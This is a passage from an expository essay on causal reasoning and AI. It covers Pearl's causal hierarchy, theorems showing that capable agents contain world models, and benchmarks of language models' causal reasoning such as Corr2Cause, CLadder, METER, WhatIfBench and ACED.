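P(recovery | do(drug)) = sum over severity of P(recovery | drug, severity) × P(severity)

If the clinic gave the drug to everyone, 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70% would recover. If it gave the drug to no one, 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80% = 55% would. The drug therefore raises the chance of recovery by 15 percentage points. The misleading calculation differs only in its weights. It gives 58% because it weights severe and mild cases by their shares among treated patients, 80% and 20%, which reflect the doctors' habits as well as the illness.

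The formula is right only if severity is the only thing that influences both who gets the drug and who recovers. Pearl points out that, in a model like this one, data on the three variables can neither confirm nor refute that assumption. A neighbouring clinic could have the same table even though its doctors toss a coin to decide who gets the drug and its nurses record severity a week later. At this clinic the drug itself makes people worse, and 80% of those who take it become severely ill, compared with 20% of those who don't. As in the first clinic, half the patients are then severe, 80% of the severe patients have taken the drug, and every other figure matches too.

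In the neighbouring clinic, the drug makes some patients severely ill, so adjusting for severity would hide the harm. The raw totals are correct there, and the doctors should stop giving the drug. Two clinics with identical records should therefore do opposite things. They differ in how doctors choose whom to treat and when nurses assess severity, and someone has to learn these facts from outside the table.

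Even a clinic that is sure of its causal model cannot answer every question about its patients. Suppose it knows that 80% of mild cases recover without the drug and 90% recover with it. If a mildly ill patient takes the drug and dies, the clinic cannot tell from these rates whether she would have lived without it. The drug may never kill anyone. In that case, of every 100 mild patients, 80 would recover either way, 10 would recover only with the drug, and 10 would die either way, so this patient would have died anyway. Alternatively, 70 might recover either way, 20 only with the drug, and 10 only without it. In that case, everyone who dies after taking the drug would have lived without it. Both cases match the recovery rates, as does any case in between.

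A randomised trial would not help, since it would produce the same 80% and 90%. Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* (2025), note that no randomised experiment can reveal the share of patients who would recover with a treatment but not without it, which is 10% in one of these stories and 20% in the other. They add that some counterfactual questions are easier. The clinic can work out what share of its treated patients would have recovered without the drug: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 80% = 40%, compared with the 58% who did recover. The clinic can therefore choose a good policy for its next patients but cannot explain a particular death. The figures do not support a doctor's belief that each death has taught her what she should have done.

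### The causal hierarchy theorem

The two clinics illustrate a general result, the causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. The theorem concerns structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of its causes and of background factors outside the model. Every such model produces facts at all three of Pearl's levels, but for almost all of these models, the facts at one level do not determine all the facts at the level above. Complete observational data are therefore not enough to answer some questions about interventions, and complete experimental data are not enough to answer some counterfactual questions.

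"Almost all" has a technical meaning here. Exceptions exist, but they are so finely balanced that picking the model's probabilities at random would have no chance of producing one. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that neither more data nor more computing time will help a system that can represent only the lower level. More patients, for example, would not have resolved the difficulty in the two clinics.

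The theorem rules out any general method for inferring the effects of actions from records alone, but it allows inferring them from records combined with some causal knowledge. The clinic used such knowledge when it assumed that severity came before treatment, and most of the paper is about which assumptions are enough to answer which questions. Researchers have a saying for this, "no causes in, no causes out", which goes back to the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. Statisticians who use other notations agree on the basic point. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, define the field as the study of the consequences of interventions and hold that it needs assumptions beyond those for studying associations.

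The theorem is also about knowing everything at a given level, which is more than most decisions require. A clinic may be able to find out whether to give the drug without knowing all the causal relations among its patients' age, diet and symptoms.

### Pearl's argument about learning machines

Pearl used the three levels in 2018 to argue that the machine learning of the time could not lead to human-level intelligence. On his account, learning systems adjust to fit a stream of data, and they stay at the level of association if the quantity they optimise depends only on the observed data. Systems at that level cannot work out what would happen under an action nobody has tried, such as banning cigarettes, or what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Human intelligence, he argued, depends on answering such questions.

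Pearl supports the claim about human intelligence by comparing evolution with engineering. Eagles developed superb eyesight over millions of years of trial and error, while people took barely a thousand years to invent eyeglasses and telescopes. He credits the difference to a mental blueprint of the world that people can alter in imagination. In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), he described deep learning's achievements as curve fitting and called the inadequacy of associations a "mathematical fact, not opinion".

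It is a mathematical fact that associations alone do not determine the effects of actions. Whether a given machine learns only from associations is an empirical question, and here the argument is weaker. A program that learns by acting and seeing the results is running experiments, even if they are clumsy ones. Bareinboim and colleagues themselves place reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards its actions bring, at the level of intervention. Pearl also never argued that machines must always lack causal knowledge. He wanted engineers to supply them with models of the world, and in the interview he expects that robots will one day tell each other "You should have done better". His argument is against one way of building intelligent machines, and it leaves open whether a machine could acquire a causal model that nobody designed into it.

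### Agents that cope with change

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent needs causal knowledge to make good decisions if it has to cope with sufficiently varied changes in its environment. Deep learning systems exploit many regularities that are not causal, but these alone are not enough for such an agent.

They give the example of a doctor who sorts patients by risk and then moves to a ward where everyone has already had a treatment that cured certain diseases and caused side effects. She knows what the treatment was, but she cannot relearn her job by making random decisions and observing the results, because patients could die. To decide well on this ward and on every other ward altered in similar ways, she must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases and symptoms affect one another.

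The theorem concerns an agent that sees some facts about its environment and makes one decision, with a payoff that depends on both the decision and the environment. Someone then changes the environment, for example by fixing a variable at some value, and tells the agent what has changed. Suppose the agent makes the best possible decision after every change of this kind, including random mixtures of changes. Then an observer who knew the payoffs and watched only the agent's decisions could reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the payoff, including things the agent never sees. This holds for almost all environments in which the best decision depends on what the environment is like. If the agent's decisions fall slightly short of the best, the reconstruction has an error that grows in proportion to the shortfall. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent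 with an accurate causal model has enough information to decide well after every such change.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a doctor gains one point by giving a painkiller to someone with disease B and loses one by giving it to someone without B. An observer wants to know how common B is on a ward where everyone has been cured of disease A. The doctor gives the painkiller on that ward. The observer then offers her a gamble in which her patient comes from that ward with probability q and otherwise from a ward where nobody has B. She gives the drug only when q is high enough. If she switches at q = 0.625, 80% of the patients cured of A must have B, because only then are her expected gains and losses equal at that point. The observer repeats this for a ward where everyone has A. If the percentage with B is different there, A influences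 B. Repeating the procedure for each variable yields the whole model.

Richens and Everitt tried a version of this on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables, where guessing which one causes the other would be right half the time. They let the simulated agent make mistakes that lost up to 30% of the difference in value between its two options. The method still found the right direction of cause about 90% of the time.

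This result partly supports Pearl, since it shows that robust intelligence requires causal knowledge. But it also means that nobody has to build that knowledge in by hand. If training produces an agent that copes with all these changes, the agent has a causal model, whether or not its designers intended it. The theorem does not show that training will produce such an agent. An agent that learned only from the clinic's table could not tell the two clinics apart, so it could not reliably decide well in both without further information.

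The theorem assumes that the agent's decision changes nothing in the environment that affects its payoff, which limits what the theorem shows about practical wisdom. A doctor's risk score meets this condition, because writing down a score does not alter the patient's disease. Treating the patient does alter it, and then the theorem applies only if the effect of treatment is already part of a payoff that everyone knows. So the theorem concerns an agent's knowledge of how its surroundings work, while the causal reading of wisdom is mainly about the consequences of one's own actions. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended to decisions that change the environment, but do not prove it.

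### Agents that can pursue many goals

In a later paper, *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues deal with actions directly. They consider an agent that moves through an environment step by step, changing it as it goes. They define a world model as the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. Others use the term much more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) counts video generators and learned simulators among the things people call world models.

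The environment in their proof has a finite number of states, any of which the agent can eventually reach from any other. Its rules never change, and the agent sees everything. People give the agent goals made up of up to n steps, such as "repair the machine, or else find an engineer and report the fault". The agent need not be perfect. Its chance of success only has to be at least a fixed fraction, 1 − δ, of the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can recover the world model. If an action really leads to some result with probability p, the recovered figure will be off by at most

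√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

An agent that can carry out longer plans must have a more accurate model. For example, if an action works 90% of the time and an agent manages 51-step goals at 90% of the best possible success rate, its model of how often the action works is off by at most about 6 percentage points. With 5,001-step goals, the maximum error is about 0.6 points.

The proof again relies on offering the agent a choice, this time to find out how often a certain action works. The agent's first move commits it to one of two goals. Both require trying the action 100 times, but one is met if the action works at most k times and the other if it works more than k times. When k is small, a competent agent picks "more than k". As an observer raises k, the agent eventually switches to "at most k". If it switches at around 90, the action works about 90% of the time.

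Richens and colleagues prove that an agent concerned only with the next step can be perfect at its task while its behaviour reveals nothing about the probabilities. It needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. An agent needs a model only when it has to carry out several steps in sequence. This fits Ravikant's definition of wisdom, which emphasises long-term consequences.

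Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but they still recovered its world model with a low average error.

The guarantee is weakest for rare events. With the same 51-step agent, if a result happens once in a thousand tries, the recovered model could show it as impossible or as happening nearly eight times in a thousand. Richens and colleagues describe this as an agent learning the common transitions and missing the unlikely ones. That is good enough for many purposes, but people often want wise advice about unlikely disasters, and an agent could be competent at a wide range of goals without knowing much about such disasters.

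The agent may also know less about causes than one that copes with changed environments. If two things always change together within a single step, it can plan well without knowing which causes the other, unless someone interferes with one of them. The theorem also shows only that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan or knows anything in the ordinary sense.

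The assumption that the agent sees everything is unrealistic; a doctor, for example, never sees the whole state of a patient. Judging by its title, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) tries to relax this assumption, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) pursues similar theorems for decisions under uncertainty. Proving that general agents need a world model also does not produce one. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the 2025 theorem as proof of the need, but argues that there is still no general-purpose model of the text-based environments in which language models act, and describes an attempt to train one.

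These theorems weaken the claim that wisdom is harder for machines than intelligence, at least if wisdom means knowledge of cause and effect. If intelligence means the ability to pursue many long-term goals, or to cope with almost any change, no machine can have it without a good deal of causal knowledge. Because that knowledge would be part of intelligence, machines could not acquire it later. The theorems don't weaken the claim if intelligence means something narrower, such as proving theorems or writing programs on request.

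### Learning from other people's experiments

A language model first learns by predicting text, which looks like the passive learning that Pearl had in mind. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a system could learn how to run experiments by reading about them.

The formal argument starts with a system that learns by imitating an expert. The expert first changes each variable in turn to see what it affects, then uses the results to reach a goal. The routine of changing each variable is easy to copy, and a system that copies it in a new situation will produce the experimental data it needs. Nothing in principle then stops the system from using the data correctly. The argument assumes that there are few variables, that they do not influence each other in circles, and that the system can act once its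 training is over. It also assumes that the system will interpret results it has never seen before, which only an experiment can show.

Lampinen and colleagues trained an agent on records of an expert working with five variables, A to E. D never influenced E in training, even indirectly, but it was a major influence in the test, where the agent had to make E as large as possible. The agent experimented, found the new link and used it, earning close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched those of an ideal causal reasoner more closely than they matched simpler strategies, including ones based on correlations. To succeed in the test, the agent had to intervene and not just observe.

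They also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. It had to work out whether colour, shape or texture made an object the right one to pick. Its instructions contained four worked examples, none of which had the feature that mattered in the test. Chinchilla could still find that feature, but only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

Explanations helped in another experiment. During training, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so no number of examples could have shown which feature counted. Agents that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape went on to choose by shape, and those that learned to predict explanations mentioning texture chose by texture. A note saying "severity assessed on admission" would similarly help to tell the clinic apart from its neighbour.

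Text is unusual because it can report the results of interventions. A table of patients records what happened, but a medical journal reports what happened when researchers assigned the drug at random. A programmers' forum reports what someone changed and whether the fault went away. Lampinen and colleagues point out that data from an experiment are still interventional when someone reads them in a paper instead of running the experiment. The model learns passively, but from other people's interventions. It does not have to infer from 58% and 70% that the drug works if it has read a report of a trial in which 70% recovered with the drug and 55% without it.

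None of this contradicts the causal hierarchy theorem, because the text contains causal information from people who did experiments and wrote down the results. Critics reply that a language model only repeats causal facts that others discovered. The five-variable experiment is evidence against this as a general rule, since the agent used a link that appeared nowhere in its training data, though its world was tiny and it learned from an expert. Published text is a much worse source to learn from. People report successes more often than failures, mistake correlations for effects, and leave out why they chose to act when they did. And if nobody has tried an action, such as a new law or a drug for a new disease, there are no reports of its effects, so the model must reason from similar cases or find out by acting.

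Lampinen and colleagues expect models that also train on their own actions to develop more reliable strategies than models that learn only passively. How well language models handle causal questions in practice has to be tested.

### Costs, dates and ends

A proof can show that something is possible, as the argument about copying an expert does, or that an agent needs something, as the theorems on causal and world models do. Neither kind of result estimates the resources or experiments required, so neither implies a date. Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world it acts in, and possibly much harder. But their formula relates the model's accuracy to the agent's skill, not to the amount of data, computing power or money needed. Experiments can also do harm. A program can crash a simulated car a million times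 to learn how to drive, but a clinic cannot treat its patients that way.

In all of these results, the agent is given its goal. Richens and Everitt fix the payoff in advance, Richens and colleagues have people give the agent its goals, and Lampinen and colleagues tell theirs which variable to maximise. An accurate causal model is useful for any payoff that depends on the things it describes. The clinic's model would be equally useful to a doctor who wanted as many patients as possible to recover and to an insurer who wanted as few as possible to live long enough to need expensive care.

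## Tests of causal reasoning, from answering questions to running experiments

A theorem can show that a capable agent needs causal knowledge, but researchers have to test language models to find out how much they have. The early tests were written questions. In the newest, an agent runs its own experiments on an unfamiliar system and recommends an action, and the testers check whether the action works. The best models now answer most well-posed causal questions correctly, but they do much worse when they have to work out for themselves what they need to know.

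### A short history, starting in 2023

In an early study, *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Emre Kıcıman and colleagues tested models on causal discovery (working out what influences what), counterfactual questions and the causes of particular events. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that the questions in this study, as in many later ones, already contained the information needed to answer them. A model may also know the answer from its training. For example, a model trained on health information doesn't need to reason about whether smoking causes lung disease or lung disease causes smoking.

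Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, turned this worry into a general objection, arguing that language models "cannot be causal". They conjectured that when a model answers a causal question correctly, its training text already stated the relevant causal facts, and the model learned them as correlations between words. On this view, a model learns that "smoking" goes with "causes cancer" much as it learns that "salt" goes with "pepper". The researchers also reported evidence that the models of the time were poor even at repeating causal facts.

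The conjecture is a plausible account of where much of a model's causal knowledge comes from, but it is less damaging than it sounds. A model that only recalls what it has read, if it recalls it accurately, can still tell a patient whether two common drugs interact badly. The objection matters for new situations, where no text contains the answer, and testers have since tried to write questions about such situations.

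*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests causal reasoning using letters in place of real things. Its dataset, Corr2Cause, has about 208,000 items. Each describes a closed system of two to six variables, lists every correlation and independence among them, and proposes a causal relation. The language model has to judge whether the relation follows from the list. It follows only if it holds in every causal model that fits the list.

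Correlations are sometimes enough to identify causes. Suppose A correlates with B and with C, but B and C are independent of each other. Then B and C must both be causes of A, because if A caused either of them, B and C would be correlated too. In the clinic, by contrast, severity, treatment and recovery all correlate with one another, and grouping the patients by any one of the three leaves the other two correlated. Many causal models fit that pattern, so the correct answer would be that "severity causes recovery" does not follow.

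Only about 15% of the test items are valid, so a model could be right about 85% of the time by rejecting everything. Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which is high only when a model finds most of the valid items without wrongly accepting many others. Random guessing scored 20.4 out of 100. GPT-4 scored 29.1, and the best of the 17 models, a small one built to judge whether one sentence follows from another, scored 33.4. Further training on Corr2Cause items lifted one model to 94.7, but its score fell to 55.5 when the testers reworded the proposed relations and to 67.9 when they renamed the variables. Changing A to Z should make little difference to anyone who has learned the rules of inference, so the model seems to have relied a good deal on phrasing.

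CLadder, which Zhijing Jin released with a different group of colleagues in the same year, covers all three levels of Pearl's ladder of causation. It is a program that writes yes-or-no questions and works out the correct answers. Each question describes a small causal model in words and gives some probabilities. The language model being tested has to say, for example, whether a certain action would make a result more likely. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) gives the original scores as 62.0% for GPT-4 and 52.2% for GPT-3.5, where guessing would get 50%. A prompt that led GPT-4 through the causal steps raised its score to 83.4% on questions about association but only to 67.5% on questions about interventions.

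CLadder also replaced the nouns with nonsense words, and the scores essentially did not change. This counts against the parrot objection in its original form, since no training text contains causal facts about nonsense words, but a model can still repeat things other than facts.

### Shortcuts in CLadder

Scores on CLadder have since risen considerably. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new questions with the program and found that current reasoning models regularly get more than 90% of them right. Some recent models do less well. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* reports how often five models treated the intervention questions, which are about actions, as questions about associations. The rates ranged from 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 48% for GPT-5.4-nano.

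Clarke and colleagues doubt that even the high scores reflect causal reasoning. Their main evidence is that a program with no understanding of causes can do nearly as well. It can answer many of the questions about the effect of an action by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". Suppose a question gave the clinic's whole table but began with the recovery rates of severe patients, 30% without the drug and 50% with it. A reader who compared only those two numbers would correctly conclude that the drug helps. To test how well such shortcuts work, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on superficial features of the questions, and it got 87% right.

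Clarke and colleagues also deleted the parts of the questions that causal reasoning requires. Removing the background conditions, the description of what causes what, or both lowered five leading models' scores by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed one or all of the probabilities, so that nobody could calculate the answer, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. GPT-5.2 was sometimes sensitive to details that should not matter. It answered one question correctly every time, but nearly always got it wrong after they deleted "hard" from "hard-working".

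The most likely explanation, in their view, is that the models saw CLadder questions in training and learned patterns in the program's output. People have copied the dataset to many public sites, so the models probably saw it, though no one outside the companies can check. Four open models that had probably not seen it scored between 52% and 64%. All four scored above 80% after training on 2,000 questions, and above 94% after 16,000. They improved at about the same rate despite large differences in size, which is consistent with learning a simple pattern.

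This is strong evidence that one can pass CLadder without causal reasoning, but weaker evidence that the models cannot reason causally. If the first two numbers usually give the right answer, a competent reasoner without the causal description can also make the obvious assumption and lose very little accuracy. The deletion of "hard" is more difficult to excuse.

Two papers report conflicting scores for leading models on CounterBench, a similar test of counterfactuals with abstract variable names. Clarke and colleagues report scores near chance, between 48.6% and 52.2%, which would suggest that the skill doesn't carry over. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, report 77% to 86% for six leading models. Differences in models, prompts or settings might explain the gap, but until someone reconciles the two results, neither is strong evidence. The random forest, trained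 only on CLadder, scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so CounterBench probably has shortcuts of its own, and a high score there wouldn't prove much either.

The dispute over whether models are parrots has therefore shifted. In 2023, critics suspected that models were reciting facts about the world. The evidence from CLadder suggests that models can also learn the patterns in a test, and using nonsense words in the questions does not prevent this.

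### Three questions about one passage

*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests causal reasoning about ordinary passages of text rather than stated probabilities. It has 4,145 passages, each with three five-option questions.

One example is a hospital report about a 58-year-old man with a blocked artery that starves part of his heart of blood. The blockage goes untreated for four hours while heart muscle dies, and the report mentions a procedure that reopens blocked vessels. The discovery question is what caused the lack of blood. The intervention question is what to expect if the doctors perform the procedure. The counterfactual question is whether less muscle would have died if the doctors had found the blockage at the first screening.

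Because all three questions concern the same passage, a difference between the levels cannot come from one level having harder passages. To limit the help from memory, Li and colleagues showed pairs of causes and effects to three language models without the passages and kept only those pairs that all three judged to have no inherent causal link. These are the percentages of correct answers when the models saw no worked examples:

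| | Discovery | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 81.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 82.2 | 72.1 |
| People | 95.8 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

People find the counterfactual questions only slightly harder than the others, while the models fall well behind. Giving Gemini 3 Pro a few worked examples raised its counterfactual score to 77.5%, still more than 13 points below the human score. Model size also matters more at the higher levels. An open Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters matched one with 32 billion on discovery, but on counterfactuals it scored 43% and the larger model scored 61%. Both leading models in the table now have stronger successors, so the gap between models and people may have narrowed.

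The wrong answers suggest what the gap consists of. On discovery questions, the models often chose a true detail from the passage that had no causal link to the question, such as the street where a car crashed. On counterfactual questions, about half of the mistakes by Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model, were statements that the passage did not support. In the hospital case, saying that the procedure would halve the man's risk of death would be this type of mistake, because the report gives no such figure.

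METER is thus partly a test of whether a model sticks to what it has read. Li and colleagues found that pointing out the relevant sentences raised scores by 2.5 to 4.6 points. It is reasonable to want a model to stick to the text, but a good doctor would bring outside knowledge to the hospital report. Some of the 18-point gap on counterfactuals may reflect models' use of outside knowledge, which lowers their scores on this test but is useful elsewhere.

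### Open-ended what-ifs

Decisions that call for wisdom seldom come with five options to choose from. Wang and colleagues built WhatIfBench, a test of 220 open questions such as "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?" The models answer in free prose, and there is no single right answer. The researchers collected questions from sites where people discuss such things for fun, then rewrote them and discarded most. Of the 220 they kept, 113 are about science and technology, 79 about history and society, and 28 about both.

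Each answer gets two scores. For the process score, GPT-5.4 breaks the answer into claims and marks where the answer presents one claim as leading to another. It passes each of these links if the answer states both claims and connects them clearly, and the score is the percentage of links that pass. For the rubric score, GPT-5.4 rates the answer from 1 to 10 on several criteria written for that question, such as whether the answer stays with the premise, explains the mechanisms and admits uncertainty. The final score is the average of the two.

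GPT-5.5 came first among six models with 64.62%, based on a process score of 65.94 and a rubric score of 63.31. Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 59.11%, and the lowest score was 51.99%. The most common fault in weak answers was naming a plausible consequence without explaining how the change would cause it.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the process score measures whether an answer spells out its causal links, and they do not claim that it measures whether those links are true. A thoroughly mistaken history of a world without smartphones could get full marks for process if it stated every step.

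The rubric also has a problem, as one of the paper's examples shows. The question is what would have happened if the United States had had female combat pilots in the Second World War. The answer predicts a modest military benefit and a larger effect on women's standing after the war, and it names the people who would have resisted. It got 5 out of 10 overall. Its lowest mark, a 3, was for failing to explain how the country might have come to allow women into combat. A historian could fairly want that explanation, but the question takes the change as given, and the instructions were to answer directly. Some of the missing 35 points may therefore reflect a failure to guess what the examiner wanted.

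The answers are marked by a language model from the same company as the top scorer, GPT-5.5. Wang and colleagues checked for favouritism by having Claude Sonnet 5 mark everything again. The ranking stayed the same and the scores changed by 0.63 points on average, so GPT-5.5's first place did not depend on having a marker from the same company. Human markers also broadly agreed with the automatic scores, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.94 between one human and another. Both language models could still favour certain kinds of explanation. The more serious gap is that no people took the test, so nobody knows whether 64.62% is far below what a well-read person would score or somewhat above it.

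The six models rank in almost the same order on WhatIfBench as on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of general AI tests, with a rank correlation of 0.94. If tracing consequences were a separate ability that developers had neglected, one might expect some highly intelligent models to be bad at it. Six models are too few to settle whether wisdom lags behind intelligence, but the result fits the view that the ability to trace consequences improves along with other abilities.

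### Repairing a failing system

In all of these tests, someone else chooses the questions. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether agents can find out for themselves what their actions do. In the main part, ACED-REPAIR, an agent takes charge of a production system whose output has dropped. It has to find the cause by experiment and recommend a repair.

One of the systems is a greenhouse whose yield has fallen. The agent receives a report and a list of about 25 controls it can change and 26 signals it can measure. It is not told that the irrigation runs at 12.1 pulses a day when the best setting is 25.6. The wrong setting stops the plants from taking up certain nutrients, which damages the leaves and lowers the yield. The dead leaf tissue is a measurable sign of the problem. Three other treatments relieve the damage without removing the cause, and three controls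 reduce the yield if the agent turns them up too far. Canopy temperature and soil moisture correlate with yield, but only because both differ between groups of plants planted at different times.

The agent can run 15 experiments. In each, it can either measure 400 units as they currently run or change any combination of controls on a fresh batch of 400. It can also write programs to analyse the results. Each turn, it sees only the latest result and its own notes, so it may lose anything it doesn't write down.

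A sensible investigator might begin by measuring, and would notice that yield correlates with soil moisture and canopy temperature. She could make the mistake of building a theory on those two correlations. She would then change the controls one at a time. A small increase in irrigation would probably help a little, and she would have to keep increasing it, and might overshoot, before finding the best setting. At 25.6 pulses a day, the typical yield rises from about 690 to about 1,040 grams per square metre each week.

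Chen and colleagues score the recommended repair by simulating it and measuring its effect on a true objective that the agent never sees. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the repair achieves:

benefit = (result with the repair − result with no change) ÷ (result with the best repair − result with no change)

A repair passes if this value is at least 0.9. If changing the irrigation is the best repair in the greenhouse, the agent must raise the yield to about 1,005. A world counts as accepted only if the agent also gives a mostly correct explanation, naming the signal that marks the hidden cause, the misleading correlations and the direction in which each effective control works.

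GPT-6 Astra succeeded on both counts in 43% of worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open models among the 12 tested scored below 4%. These figures are not very stable, since GPT-6.1 Sol scored 43%, 22% and 31% in three runs on the same 54 worlds.

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 53% of worlds when judged only by whether its repair worked. This is arguably the more relevant number for practical wisdom, since Aristotle's experienced doctor can cure a patient without knowing why the remedy works.

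The worlds come in nine types, and each type misleads an agent that trusts the records in a different way. The table gives the percentage of each type that the three leading models repaired. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 come from the full set of 540 worlds, and those for the other two come from three runs on the smaller set.

| What makes the system misleading | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
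|---|---|---|---|
| Something that accompanies the loss looks like its cause | 53 | 61 | 61 |
| The records leave out some cases | 58 | 56 | 50 |
| The records point in the wrong direction | 38 | 56 | 39 |
| The cause is hidden and only one control reaches it | 65 | 83 | 61 |
| One control improves the reported result but not the true one | 72 | 78 | 72 |
| Too little and too much of a control both fail | 37 | 72 | 61 |
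| Two controls work mainly in combination | 3 | 61 | 50 |
| Two separate causes each explain part of the loss | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another, and there is a second cause | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The last two rows show almost total failure. GPT-6 Astra's 6% is one success in eighteen attempts, from three runs on each of six worlds per type. Both types require the agent to deal with two separate causes. In the subgroup worlds, Claude Opus 5.5 three times wrote exactly the right rule for whom to treat, but each time it left out the repair for the other cause.

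GPT-6 Astra can combine two controls that only work together, so its difficulty with two separate causes isn't simply a matter of handling two things at once. Partial success may mislead it. Repairing one of two separate causes brings a real improvement, and an agent with few experiments left may think the job is done. A doctor can make the same mistake when a patient with two illnesses improves after treatment for one. This is less likely with controls that work only in combination, because neither looks like the answer by itself and the agent keeps searching. The 90% pass mark also hides partial progress, since an agent that repairs one of two causes fails despite having done some good.

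### Where the investigations stop

Chen and colleagues knew the whole model behind each world, so they could see how far each investigation got by checking every experiment an agent ran as if it were the final recommendation.

Most of the open models failed early. In more than half of the worlds, they never tested an effective control by itself. Claude Opus 5.5 tested one by itself in 59% of worlds, but in the direction that helps in only 44%. In some worlds, the records suggest lowering a control that should be raised. An agent that believes them will try the wrong direction and may then give up on the right control.

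The two GPT-6 models mostly avoided this error. They tested the right controls in the right direction in nearly 90% of worlds, but tried a complete working repair in only about half. They usually lacked the right dose or a second control. Such an agent has learned which action matters and needs only to search more thoroughly, which is a different problem from confusing correlation with causation.

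Once an agent had tried a repair that worked, it recommended that repair 95% of the time, but only 55% of working repairs came with a correct explanation of the cause.

Some of the failures had to do with memory and budget. When Chen and colleagues let agents see the full history of their work instead of their own notes, GPT-6 Astra's acceptance rate rose from 41% in its first run to 56%, but the change made no difference for GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5's rate rose from 17% to 30% when it could run 30 experiments instead of 15. Keeping good notes and using a budget well are arguably part of practical wisdom, but a developer can also largely supply them from outside, with a better notebook or a larger budget.

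### A short script does nearly as well

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with a simple fixed procedure that uses no knowledge of greenhouses. It takes one batch of measurements and ranks the controls by how strongly they correlate with the output. It then tests the top three in both directions and searches for the best dose of the most promising one or two. The procedure repaired about 51% of the worlds in the smaller set, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra. On the full set, it repaired 52.8%, compared with 36.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. Trying controls and doses at random repaired 8.3%.

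The script had the advantage of keeping all its data in memory and never having to put a request into words. It failed completely on the two hardest types of world, those with two separate causes and those with a subgroup that needs different treatment. Since these make up two-ninths of the full set, it must have repaired about two-thirds of the rest.

The agents' scores are less impressive given that a short script with no general intelligence can match the best agent at finding repairs. They are also less discouraging, because the agents can write and run programs and so could in principle follow a similar method. Most of them lacked the discipline to test each candidate in both directions and then look for the right dose, which a developer can teach much more easily than a concept of causation. The script doesn't help with the two hardest types, where the agents would need something better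 than anyone has shown them.

### Unfamiliar on purpose

The names in ACED-REPAIR are realistic, but the causal roles are random. Irrigation causes the problem in one greenhouse but could be a control that does nothing in another. Knowing about plants is therefore no advantage, and someone who trusts that knowledge might even do worse.

Chen and colleagues designed it this way so that agents would have to establish the cause by experiment. As a result, the scores may understate how agents would do in a familiar setting. A real grower with a poor crop checks the water first, because water is often the problem, and 15 experiments are much more useful for testing five possible causes than 25 equally likely ones. Language models have a great deal of background knowledge about crops, data centres and hospital wards, but it gives them no advantage in ACED-REPAIR. On the other hand, people tend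 to want help when the usual explanation has failed, and background knowledge can then mislead in just this way. Chen and colleagues suggest building worlds in which such knowledge narrows the search without giving the answer. They did not test people, so it isn't known how a trained engineer would do with the same 15 experiments and scrambled roles.

The random roles also make ACED-REPAIR a good test of the parrot objection. GPT-6 Astra could not have learned from any text that irrigation was the cause of the problem in this particular greenhouse. When it repairs half of the worlds, it is using causal facts it learned by acting. Someone who agrees with Zečević and colleagues could reply that the model has read about how to experiment, which is probably true. But Lampinen and colleagues found that a system can still discover new facts with a method it learned passively. For the causal reading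 of wisdom, it matters that the agent knows what its action will do, and an agent that has just tested a repair on 400 units knows this, wherever it learned to test things.

ACED leaves out some of what makes consequences hard to foresee. Nothing in its worlds unfolds over time, so the agent sees the full effect of each change at once. A bad experiment uses up one of fifteen attempts and harms nobody. An agent could do very well on ACED and still be poor at foreseeing long-term consequences.

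### When somebody else asks the question

The second part of the test, ACED-QUERY, also uses hidden causal models, but the agent gets a specific question and four turns to gather data and answer it. The simplest questions are about a single relationship, such as whether one variable affects another. Nine of the 17 models tested got at least 96% of these right with at least one version of the software around them. A harder set of questions includes listing all the causes of something and choosing between actions. On this set, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 94%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 91% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 90%.

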